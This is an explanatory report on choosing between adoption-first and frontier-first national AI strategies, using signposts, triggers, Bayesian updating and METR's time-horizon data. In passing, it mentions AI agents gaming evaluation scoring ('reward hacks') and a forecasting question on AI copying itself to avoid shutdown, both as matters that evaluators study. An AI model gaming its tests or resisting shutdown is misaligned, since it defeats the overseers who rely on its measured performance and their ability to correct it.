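# Signposts for shifting a state between adoption-first and frontier-first AI strategy

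## Adoption-first and frontier-first strategies

A national AI strategy sets out which AI projects and products a government will fund, buy, let companies export and protect. An adoption-first strategy gives priority to spreading AI through the economy, the government and export markets. A frontier-first strategy gives priority to building, securing or guaranteeing access to the most capable AI systems. The choice between them depends on a forecast of how fast AI will progress. In a fast world, progress accelerates within a few years, largely because AI does much of the research. In a slow world, progress stays steady or flattens, and most gains come through years of adoption. Nobody knows yet which world this is, so a government that commits to either strategy also needs signposts, which are observable indicators it picks in advance to check whether the strategy's assumptions still hold.

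A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through many specialised chips, adjusting the model's weights (its internal numbers) until it performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training has a large upfront cost, while the cost of inference grows with use. Both require computing power, or "compute". Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and the developer can raise the price, refuse a customer or shut off the service.

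### What a government does differently

A state would spend the same money differently under the two strategies. In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) calls people "sprinters" if they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, which he defines as human-level intelligence) very soon, and "marathoners" if they expect AI to spread gradually, sector by sector. Webster argues that if the United States accepted the sprinters' assumptions, it would rank AI above every other long-term security investment, even cutting back or scrapping its next fighter aircraft and its next attack submarine, whereas under the marathoners' assumptions it would fund AI case by case.

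A government's budget gives it limited influence over AI strategy, at least in the United States. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025 and private AI investment at more than $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. When companies decide most of the spending, a government has to influence strategy mainly through permits, export rules, purchases and officials' public statements.

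The two strategies conflict over chip exports. A frontier-first government keeps advanced chips for itself and denies them to rivals. An adoption-first government wants foreign customers to run its companies' models on its companies' hardware, and may lose a sale to a competitor each time it refuses an export licence. Webster describes a halfway position in which a United States racing to the frontier loosens chip controls on the Middle East and encourages data centres there, so that partners bear part of the cost. This risks giving Chinese companies access to the chips.

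Training suits a few very large data centres built wherever electricity is available soonest, while inference suits smaller sites near users. Webster suggests powering many of these smaller sites with solar panels and batteries, because demand probably peaks during working hours.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) recommend protecting weights, training data and data centres against theft and sabotage in an all-out race for the frontier. (Jake Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025; Tal Feldman built AI systems in the US government.) Where rivals can copy a model anyway, Sullivan and Feldman see little benefit in secrecy and suggest publishing or widely licensing safe versions, so that the world runs on American or allied systems. A government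 can tighten security rules later, but it should be slow to release weights because it cannot recall them once they have been downloaded.

Under an adoption-first strategy, ordinary agencies buy AI for routine work, which also gives suppliers a dependable customer. A frontier-first government buys for its security services first and, at the extreme, directs industry, for which Sullivan and Feldman mention the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law that gives the president broad authority over industry for national defence. On skills, Webster's sprinters want immediate visas for elite researchers, while his marathoners expand technical education at home and build talent links with partners, especially India. Export finance is almost entirely an adoption-first tool. The US provides it through the Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that funds projects abroad. Sullivan and Feldman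 would give the agency more capital and a wider remit if the contest depended on whose systems spread first.

In practice, states mix adoption-first and frontier-first strategies. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China, only one of which is innovation at the frontier. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a study for the research institute RAND, sort the American options into six archetypal strategies and look for "no-regret" steps on which any comprehensive strategy could build. A state shifts between adoption-first and frontier-first by moving some officials, electricity, export licences and money from one purpose to the other, while most of its programme continues.

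### The case for adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, supplies most of the theory. He starts from the idea of a general-purpose technology, which keeps improving, has uses across the whole economy and gains from other inventions. Steam power and electricity are the usual examples. Such a technology does little for productivity at first, because companies have to retrain workers and rearrange factories, and other inventors have to develop complementary technologies (steam turbines, in the case of electricity). The country whose economy makes these adjustments most widely grows faster for a long time, and long-run growth supports military and diplomatic power. Ding argues that the main difference between good and bad adopters is "skill infrastructure", the schools, institutes and degree courses that train large numbers of competent engineers.

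*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's historical evidence. Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because mechanisation spread across its industries. Germany had the leading chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes through many trades. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American companies put computers to wider use. The gains were slow to arrive, and Ding says in the South China Morning Post interview *China vs. USA* (2026) that the boost to American productivity from electrification came four decades after the first dynamo.

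Ding has also tried to measure the difference between inventing and adopting. His testimony to a US Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), split the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, the World Intellectual Property Organization's ranking of countries, into two groups. On innovation indicators, such as the quality of the top three universities, China's average rank was 13.8 and the United States' was 11.9. On diffusion indicators, such as links between universities and businesses, China's average rank fell to 47.2, against 26.9 for the United States. Ding calls this China's "diffusion deficit". Averaging ranks is a crude measure, and these ranks predate ChatGPT. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) agrees with Ding that deployment decides the contest, but it argues that China is ahead, possibly by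 years, in putting AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

Ding turned the theory into a programme in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (September 2025). He argues that security officials in Washington picture a sprint that ends within a few years, when one country introduces AGI. He expects a "diffusion marathon" instead, and spends most of the paper on how the United States should run it. His earlier Senate testimony proposed similar measures, such as support for community colleges that train AI workers, and applied technology centres and field services that help small businesses adopt AI techniques. Part of his complaint is that most politicians don't see such measures as part of a race.

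A separate argument for adoption does not rely on history. In *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* (2023), Schneider and Mittelsteadt wrote that any lead in algorithms would be fleeting, because researchers change employers, spies steal secrets and open-source developers publish their work. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who admitted that a state would succeed in stealing his company's model weights if it made doing so its top priority. If a lead cannot last, a government should put its effort into using AI well. This argument depends on the ease of catching up, which is how quickly and cheaply a follower can match a leader's capabilities.

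Daniel Drezner, one of Ding's reviewers, points out that nobody can identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and that even far-sighted politicians lack the incentive to pursue a pay-off decades away. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, also reviewers, ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate and could drive its own spread by self-replicating. In Ding's theory, the pay-off takes decades because people need that long to retrain and reorganise. If AI systems do a good part of that work, the wait will be shorter, but the history of the steam engine and the dynamo can't help anyone estimate by how much. Ding's own testimony is limited to economic growth, and he concedes that innovation may rightly come first where military power or control of supply chains is at stake.

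### The case for the frontier

If AI systems become good enough to do AI research, the leading developer can use its best model to build a better one, which then speeds up work on its successor. A lead of a few months, which would mean little in most industries, could widen into a gap that rivals never close, because the leader makes more progress each month than they do. Sullivan and Feldman write that under those conditions even a narrow lead could prove decisive, and massive investment at the frontier makes sense. Some people go further and hold that catching up would become effectively impossible once AI improves itself. Sullivan and Feldman treat this as a limiting case and do not rely on it.

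The case for a frontier-first strategy requires more than compounding progress. Rivals must also be unable to copy improvements as they appear. If they can steal the model weights or use distillation (training a cheaper model to imitate a better one), the leader's faster progress speeds them up too. The leader must also turn its capability into military or economic strength while it is still ahead, which requires rapid adoption.

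Webster thinks a failed all-in bet would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and could let China cement its industrial dominance. The opposite mistake, dismissing AI as a bubble, would leave the United States scrambling to catch up at greater expense than either a sprint or a marathon would have required. He recommends the marathon "for now" because it is the easiest position to scale up or down. His reasoning rested partly on his view in August 2025 that AGI was unlikely in the near term. It also assumes that a government running the marathon would notice its mistake in time to start sprinting.

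### Three questions and eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman published their essay in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 to make people in this argument state which future they are assuming. They ask three questions. The first is whether AI progress will accelerate toward superintelligence, an AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or plateau for a long while at a "bounded and jagged" level, where AI is brilliant at mathematics or coding but poor at judgment. The second is whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard for others to copy. The third is whether China is racing for the frontier or putting its resources into adoption because it expects to be able to imitate later. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

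| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Accelerates | Hard | Races | Mobilise to reach and secure the frontier first |
| Two | Accelerates | Hard | Does not race | Guard a lone lead, pace it for safety, share access with allies |
| Three | Accelerates | Easy | Races | Race defensively and strengthen cyber, biological and infrastructure defences |
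| Four | Accelerates | Easy | Does not race | Use a brief lead to build defences, or hold back to avoid proliferation |
| Five | Plateaus | Hard | Races | Fund research steadily and push adoption at home and abroad |
| Six | Plateaus | Hard | Does not race | Use a comfortable lead for medicine, education and industry |
| Seven | Plateaus | Easy | Races | Make the spread of American systems a pillar of foreign policy |
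| Eight | Plateaus | Easy | Does not race | Let investment follow revenue and make allied systems the default |

China races in both World One and World Seven, so comparing them isolates the effects of the pace of progress and the ease of catching up. In World One, the United States might consider a second Manhattan Project, with public money, secrecy and close coordination between government and industry. Officials would have to choose between one central project, which is easier to guard, and several competing laboratories, which may succeed sooner. They would tighten chip controls as far as they could enforce them. They would also have reason to talk to Beijing, since neither country wants to lose control of its own AI systems, but a pact to slow down would be hard to verify and tempting to break. If the United States won the race, it would have to decide whether to stop others from following.

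World Seven calls for almost the opposite strategy. No country can monopolise a capability for long, and investors hold back because rivals copy whatever they fund. The advantage goes to the country whose systems other countries install first. The government would help American and allied companies build data centres and networks around the world, and it would worry less about secrecy. Chip controls would lose much of their value and might in extreme cases hurt the export effort. Frontier research would still continue. Sullivan and Feldman think that, with China racing, the United States would need to innovate at the same pace or faster to protect its cyber and military position.

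If copying becomes easy and nothing else changes, World One becomes World Three, where the United States still races but spends far more on withstanding attacks by whoever else has the technology. If copying becomes hard in World Seven, the result is World Five, where adoption remains the overriding task but guarding models and controlling chips become worthwhile again. Pace mostly determines how urgent the frontier is, while ease of catching up mostly determines how much there is to gain from guarding it.

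The question about progress covers both how capable AI eventually becomes and how soon. A world that reaches superintelligence in 2060 belongs in the top half of the table, but for a government writing next year's budget, its progress is slow. The answers also change over time. Export controls make catching up harder, and Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers are currently aiming at AI as a general-purpose technology, not at AGI.

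Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to use the table by picking the world they think most likely, testing each policy against it, and then hedging against the worst of the others. They also want officials to have a plan ready for each of the eight worlds. Intelligence agencies should track movement along the three axes, for example in the pace of frontier progress, how quickly others replicate new capabilities, and Chinese investment, and should update the odds of each world as evidence comes in. This advice is sound, but it leaves out the hard part, which is specifying the readings at which a plan should change (triggers) and how to judge how far any reading should move the odds.

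### The frontier for a middle power

Most states cannot train a leading model. Segal counts forty notable models produced in the United States in 2024, fifteen in China and three in Europe. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in the large chip clusters that train and run AI, and China had 15 percent. For Japan, India, South Korea, a Gulf state or a member of the European Union, "frontier-first" must mean something more modest, and it can take three forms.

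A government can back a national developer, which gives it control of the weights and keeps people who know how to train models in the country. It must then either match the spending of American companies every year or accept a less capable model. Several governments can share the cost of a joint developer, but they have to agree on where to put the data centres, who holds the weights and who gets served first in a crisis. A state can also seek guaranteed access, using a contract or treaty to secure the use of a foreign frontier model, perhaps running in data centres on its own soil.

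Access to AI models costs less than developing them at the frontier, but it is only as reliable as the guarantee behind it. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Open-weight models offer some protection because no supplier can withdraw a copy that a ministry runs on its own machines, but their value depends on how far they trail closed models. Bargaining power offers more protection. One speaker in CFR's *The AI Trilemma* advised European leaders to drop the "pipe dream of total independence" and double down on companies that everyone else needs, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines for chip factories, and Arm, the British firm whose chip designs are in nearly all smartphones.

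If AI advances slowly and catching up is easy, a national or joint developer can stay within reach of the leaders, and middle powers may be right to hope that adopting AI will matter at least as much as inventing it. But if models continue to require enormous amounts of energy, compute and capital, and AI also speeds up its own development, Segal expects middle powers never to catch up. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues that rapid progress will frustrate ambitions for autonomy. A government that fears this outcome should negotiate access to suppliers' models early, while the suppliers still want its market and machines more than it needs the models.

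## What makes an indicator useful for changing strategy

The problem of choosing in advance which indicator readings should change a plan predates AI. The US Army faced it at the end of the Cold War, when its long-range planners were trying to describe how the Army would fight thirty years ahead. Their exercise, Army 21, had relied on extending current trends. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, objected that trends lose their predictive power when the future is very uncertain. They wanted planners to begin with what they could know, the assumptions their existing plan depended on.

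### Assumptions, signposts and triggers

Dewar and his colleagues at RAND divided the work into five steps. Planners first list the assumptions whose failure would force large changes to the plan. They then identify the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could overturn during the plan's period. For each of these, they define signposts to watch, shaping actions to try to prevent the failure (or cause it, if they would welcome it), and hedging actions to prepare for it. Picnic organisers can't stop the rain, for example, but they can hedge by clearing a space indoors. In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the most important assumptions "load-bearing". An adoption-first strategy has at least two: that progress will stay gradual throughout the plan, and that a country that doesn't lead will still be able to get good models.

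A signpost, in the 1993 definition, "clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". To do this, it must be genuine (not faked) and unambiguous, and Dewar and colleagues thought the second requirement was usually harder to meet. One Army 21 assumption was that the Army would keep its leading role in maintaining global stability, and the planners imagined a world in which the United Nations took over that role. UN intervention in one conflict would prove little, and even intervention in three of the next four would leave room for doubt. Someone would have to weigh the interventions against the conflicts the UN left to the Americans and judge how many were enough.

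Technical assumptions were easier to watch. The Army also assumed that its long-range weapons would stay effective, and planners could test that assumption by looking for demonstrations of countermeasures. They knew roughly how long a weapon takes to get from demonstration to the field, so they could also estimate when a demonstrated countermeasure might be in use.

Political signposts can be specific. In the 1980s Shell was considering an expensive platform for the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Prices could collapse if European governments dropped an informal 35 percent limit on the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets. Shell's planners worked out what a Soviet opening would look like and named people who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan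 to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. This success was picked out afterwards, so it is weak evidence that the method works.

In 2001 the policy analysts Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave added the trigger, a critical value of a signpost at which the government takes an action it has already specified. Officials then debate the response before the reading arrives, when fewer of them know whose reputation it will hurt. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, joined such decisions into sequences. Each policy has a tipping point, the conditions under which it stops meeting its objective. Planners draw the possible sequences as lines on a diagram like a metro map, with stations where they can change from one policy to another.

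A trigger also has to come far enough before the harm to leave time to complete the change in strategy. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), a case study of flooding in New Zealand, distinguishes an early signal from the trigger for changing course, and both from the harmful threshold that the change is meant to avoid.

### The Thames flood plan

London's flood defences are a working example. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates, closes to keep storm tides out of the city. The *TE2100 Plan* (2012), from the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, covers flood defence along the whole estuary for the rest of the century. The Agency did not know how fast the sea would rise, so it left the largest decision open and set out how it would know when to make it.

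*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008), a conference paper on the method, links indicators to decision points and construction times. Engineers estimate when an indicator will reach the value at which a defence is no longer good enough, then subtract the time needed to plan and build a replacement. To use invented numbers, if the sea will reach the critical level in 2070 and a new barrier takes 25 years, the decision is due in 2045. If new measurements suggest 2060 instead, the decision moves to 2035, long before a flood would reveal that the old estimate was wrong.

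As the sea rises, operators will have to close the Barrier for ordinary high tides as well as storms. Frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance, which makes the gates less reliable, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. *Before the flood*, a press article, reports that the Agency's guidance sets a maximum of 50 closures a year, and that the Barrier closed four times in the 1980s and 35 times in the 1990s. Raising the river walls upstream postpones the problem, because operators can then let higher tides through. The larger options in *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) include improving the present Barrier, adding flood storage, building a new barrier, and building one with locks so that boats can pass while the gates are closed for everyday tides.

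The Agency checks its indicators every five years and revises the plan every ten. *Taking an adaptive approach* summarises its ten-year monitoring review, which found that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated over the last few decades and that climate change was wearing out the defences faster. The Agency then brought forward the deadline for adapting the upstream defences by 15 years, to 2050, and the deadline for choosing what replaces the present system from 2050 to 2040, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. All the options for that replacement stay open until 2040.

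A government would like to do the same with AI, but the Thames planners have several advantages. The rate of sea level rise does not double in a year, nobody profits from misreporting a tide gauge, and engineers know roughly how long a barrier takes to build. The planners can also measure what causes the floods, whereas a government has to infer whether it is in a fast world from readings that could occur in a fast or a slow one.

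### Separating fast worlds from slow ones

The inference uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to follow with odds. A government that puts the probability of a fast world at 30 percent has odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. When a reading arrives, the government multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is in a fast world than in a slow one:

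new odds = old odds × (probability of the reading in a fast world ÷ probability of the reading in a slow world)

Suppose there are two indicators. Indicator A would probably appear in a fast world, but it would also appear fairly often in a slow one. Indicator B has only an even chance of appearing in a fast world, but it would be very surprising in a slow one.

| | Indicator A | Indicator B |
|---|---|---|
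| Probability of appearing in a fast world | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability of appearing in a slow world | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio if it appears | 2 | 10 |
| Probability of a fast world if it appears | 46% | 81% |
| Probability of a fast world if it does not | 12.5% | 18% |
| Overall chance that it appears | 52% | 18.5% |

Indicator A is more likely than indicator B to appear in a fast world, but B is much stronger evidence when it appears, because A would also appear 40 percent of the time in a slow world. New AI models beat old ones in slow worlds too, so a record test score is not by itself a sign of acceleration, though newspapers report it as one. A more useful indicator is an improvement so large or so early that a slow world would rarely produce it.

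An indicator's failure to appear by its due date is also evidence. The absence of A cuts the probability of a fast world from 30 percent to 12.5 percent, more than the absence of B does, because most fast worlds would have produced A by then. A government therefore needs to write down a date as well as a value for each indicator, or it will notice only the readings that point to a fast world.

All these probabilities are judgments, and the one for the slow world needs the most care when an indicator is rare. If B's true probability in a slow world is 0.2 instead of 0.05, its likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2.5, and observing B raises the probability of a fast world to 52 percent instead of 81. Nobody can count how often B occurs in slow worlds, because there is no record of many past ones.

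### Crossing the threshold for a switch

A reading can be informative and still make no difference to what a government should do. Call *a* the loss from following a frontier-first strategy in a slow world, compared with having chosen correctly, and *b* the loss from following an adoption-first strategy in a fast world. If the probability of a fast world is *p*, the expected loss from frontier-first is (1 − *p*) × *a*, and the expected loss from adoption-first is *p* × *b*. Frontier-first is the better choice when *p* × *b* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *a*, which rearranges to:

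*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If missing a fast world is four times as bad as preparing for one that never comes (*b* = 4*a*), the threshold is 0.2. Webster's view that dismissing AI would be the worse mistake implies a threshold below 0.5.

If the probability again starts at 30 percent and the two losses are equal, the government should follow adoption-first. If A appears, the probability rises to 46 percent, still below the 50 percent needed to switch, and if A doesn't appear, the probability falls. A is worthless for this decision because the government does the same thing either way. If B appears, the probability rises to 81 percent and the government should switch. If each loss is 100 units, the expected loss is 30 units with no indicator or with A alone. Watching B, and switching if it appears, reduces the expected loss to 18.5 units.

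With *b* = 4*a*, the threshold is 20 percent. The same 30 percent probability is already above it, so the government should be following frontier-first and needs to know what would justify going back to adoption-first. The absence of either indicator would justify it, because either one takes the probability below 20 percent. A is now useful, and its absence gives a clearer result than the absence of B, which leaves the probability only just below the threshold.

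Ranking AI indicators by usefulness therefore requires saying what the government believes now and how it compares the two mistakes. Ministers may dislike putting numbers on *a* and *b*, but if they choose a trigger without doing so, they have still made the comparison without disclosing it.

The calculation also treats a strategy as a single choice, but section one described a set of separate actions, each with its own *a* and *b*. Stricter security at a data centre wastes little in a slow world and might prevent a serious theft in a fast one. If its *a* is a tenth of its *b*, the threshold is 1/11, or 9 percent, and a government that puts the probability of a fast world at 30 percent should already have done it. Cancelling a weapons programme to pay for computing power has a much larger *a* and needs much stronger evidence. A state can set a different trigger for each action, so that weaker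 evidence is enough for those that waste little and can be reversed.

### Acting in time

Even a reading that separates the worlds and crosses the threshold is no use if it comes too late. Three delays have to fit into the time left, counting from the moment the change begins in the world to the moment when acting on it stops helping:

time to detect + time to decide + time to implement ≤ time left

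Lead time is the part of this that remains once the reading is in. It has to cover the decision and the implementation.

Whether an indicator gives enough warning depends partly on how long the action it triggers would take. Suppose a research group publishes a measurement every three months, and analysts want three unusual readings before they believe that growth has changed, since a new growth rate is hard to tell from noise. Detection takes nine months, and ministers take six more to decide. If the action is a new power supply for data centres and takes three years, the total is four years and three months. If the fast world allows two years, the indicator is useless for the power supply. It may still be good enough for new security rules that take three months to bring in, because the total is then eighteen months.

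Dewar and colleagues turned this into a procedure for deciding what to do now. For each action, planners ask whether they will be warned that the assumption is failing early enough for the action to work. If so, they can wait. If no warning will come, they ask whether the action would still help once the assumption has plainly failed. An action that fails these checks has to go on the list for immediate consideration, because it would come too late if planners waited for the signpost. One Army 21 example was the arrival of a weapon that made American ones ineffective, as anti-tank weapons had surprised armies in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War. The report recommended hedging against this at once.

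Governments can get warning sooner by accepting weaker evidence, such as one unusual reading instead of three. In the example, this saves six months but lets in more false alarms, which lowers the likelihood ratio. The trade-off is difficult for projects that are both expensive and slow, such as power stations, because they need the strongest evidence and the earliest start. A state can split these projects into stages, securing sites and grid connections on early evidence at modest cost, and committing the construction money only after a stronger reading.

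### Indicators that move together

Several weak indicators can add up to strong evidence, but only if each contributes something new. Suppose a government watches A and two other indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the three are independent within each kind of world, the government can multiply their ratios to get 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which raises the probability of a fast world from 30 to 77 percent. If the second and third always appear when A does, they add nothing, and the probability is still 46 percent. A government that multiplied the ratios anyway would cross a 50 percent threshold and change its national strategy because it had counted one piece of evidence three times.

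Most real cases fall in between. The correct procedure is to estimate the probability of the second reading in each world, given that the first has appeared. If that probability is 0.95 in a fast world and 0.9 in a slow one, the second indicator has a ratio of only 1.06, and the two indicators together bring the probability of a fast world to about 47.5 percent.

AI indicators overlap a great deal. Different tests measure the same handful of frontier models, so one strong release moves many scores in the same month. Rising chip orders, data-centre construction and company valuations can all come from a single wave of investor enthusiasm. Analysts can check for overlap by asking what would produce all the readings at once if AI progress were slow. If there is an easy answer, they should treat the group as one signpost. Evidence with different causes is much more informative, such as a measured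 gain in research speed alongside a test result from an outside evaluator.

### Searching for informative questions about AI

The invented indicators above are probably more informative than real ones. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, has twice tried to find real indicators, both times to help estimate how likely AI is to destroy humanity or cause a comparable catastrophe by 2100. This differs from asking whether progress will be fast, but the difficulty is similar because people wanted to know which events in the next few years should change their minds about a distant outcome.

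In the first study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptical group, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records on short-term predictions, put it at 0.12 percent. They looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Neither side moved much toward the other during the project. On average, the participants expected the answer to one of the best cruxes to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups, or roughly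 one percentage point out of twenty.

*All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people who disagree often see the world in different terms, so a shared list of questions like "if X happens, how likely is Y?" may miss the reasons each side has for its view. A cabinet divided in this way would probably stay divided after most indicator readings. This is a reason to settle triggers in advance, because ministers who can't agree on a probability may still be able to agree on what to do if a particular event happens.

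The second study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), focused on finding better questions. FRI researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking which events would shift their estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions and filtered them. Eight superforecasters and eleven experts then estimated how likely each remaining event was and how high the extinction risk would be if it happened, though each expert saw only some of the questions.

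The team used those judgments to calculate how much of a person's uncertainty the answer to a question would remove on average. Scores range from zero, if the answer is irrelevant, to 100 percent, if it settles the matter. The score also depends on how likely the event is, so a shocking event that almost nobody expects usually scores low. Indicator A from the table would score about 12 percent and indicator B about 22 percent.

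The best real question with an answer by 2030 scored 3.55 percent among the superforecasters. The question was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet or other parts of ordinary life. Most of that score came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction a hundredfold if it occurred. The question scored 25 percent for that respondent and averaged about 0.5 percent for the other seven. The next best question was whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, would double every two years until 2030. It scored 1.68 percent among the superforecasters and 0.64 percent among the experts.

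The interviews were still worth doing. Questions from McCaslin and colleagues with an answer by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold (p = .025, meaning a difference this large would be unusual if the two sets were equally informative). But even these questions were only slightly informative, and with so few respondents, none of the differences between individual questions in the main survey was statistically significant. Choosing questions by instinct also worked badly. The experts rated a question about AI systems buying goods on their own second among the 2030 questions, although the team had picked it at random from the bottom half of its first ranking.

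The experts' scores averaged 0.63 percent for questions with answers by 2030 and 5.9 percent for those with answers between 2040 and 2070. The superforecasters' scores hardly differed between the two periods. If the experts are right, the separation test and the timing test conflict directly, because the most informative readings arrive when governments have the least time to use them. Signposts for the pace of AI should do somewhat better, since rapid progress would become visible within years, while extinction by 2100 is a much more distant target.

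The study also found that four alarming events together would raise superforecasters' estimates of extinction by much less than the product of their separate effects. Seven superforecasters judged every combination of four top questions. If all four events happened, they would raise their estimate 10.7-fold, from 0.94 percent to about 10 percent. Asked about each event separately, the superforecasters had given average increases of 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4 times. Multiplied together, those come to about 1,400 times, which would push the estimate far above 100 percent. Overlap between the events explains only part of the difference. A few extreme answers also inflated the separate averages, and two people had raised their starting estimates in the months between the surveys. Still, two of the separate averages, 13.4 and 23.2, were each larger than the increase for all four events together.

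## Growth in the length of tasks AI agents complete

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it work in many steps, for example by running code, reading the result and trying again. METR rates agents by their time horizon, the length of task they complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Length is the time the task takes a skilled person. METR's chart of time horizons since 2019 is probably the most famous evidence that AI is progressing quickly. It matters for national strategy because, if AI progress is fast, AI will do much of the research, and research is made up of long tasks. A government would want to know at once if the horizon's doubling time suddenly shortened, but the measurements are much noisier than the chart's smooth line suggests.

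### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as answering a question about programming syntax, take a person a few seconds. One of the harder tasks, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies without breaking any of its features, took programmers about eight hours. Every task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result.

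METR first pays professionals to attempt the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

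METR's staff then connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and fix any spurious failures on a small practice set. The agent attempts each task in the main set six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can produce. Reviewers look for "reward hacks", attempts in which the agent games the scoring instead of doing the work, and rescore them.

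Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's successes and failures. One way to write it is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon (the task length at which the probability of success is one half), and *k* sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon, the task length at which the probability is 0.8, is *h* divided by 4^(1/*k*).

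The 50 and 80 percent horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, both on METR's older set of tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to alarm over a later model, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that a 50 percent bar shows nothing about reliability. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates. It doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and could be distorted by a few broken ones. Putting Opus 4.5's two figures into the formula gives a 99 percent horizon of about seven seconds, which mostly reflects the shape METR assumed for the curve.

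A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long an agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that horizon is an average across tasks. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project. Someone who already knew the code would usually be faster, so METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need at work.

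### From four minutes to sixteen hours

In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following a few data points too closely. METR reported that month, in a post on its modelling assumptions, that the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The table mixes figures from before and after the correction.

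| Model | Released | 50% horizon | METR's interval | Relative to March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | Before |
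| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range | After |

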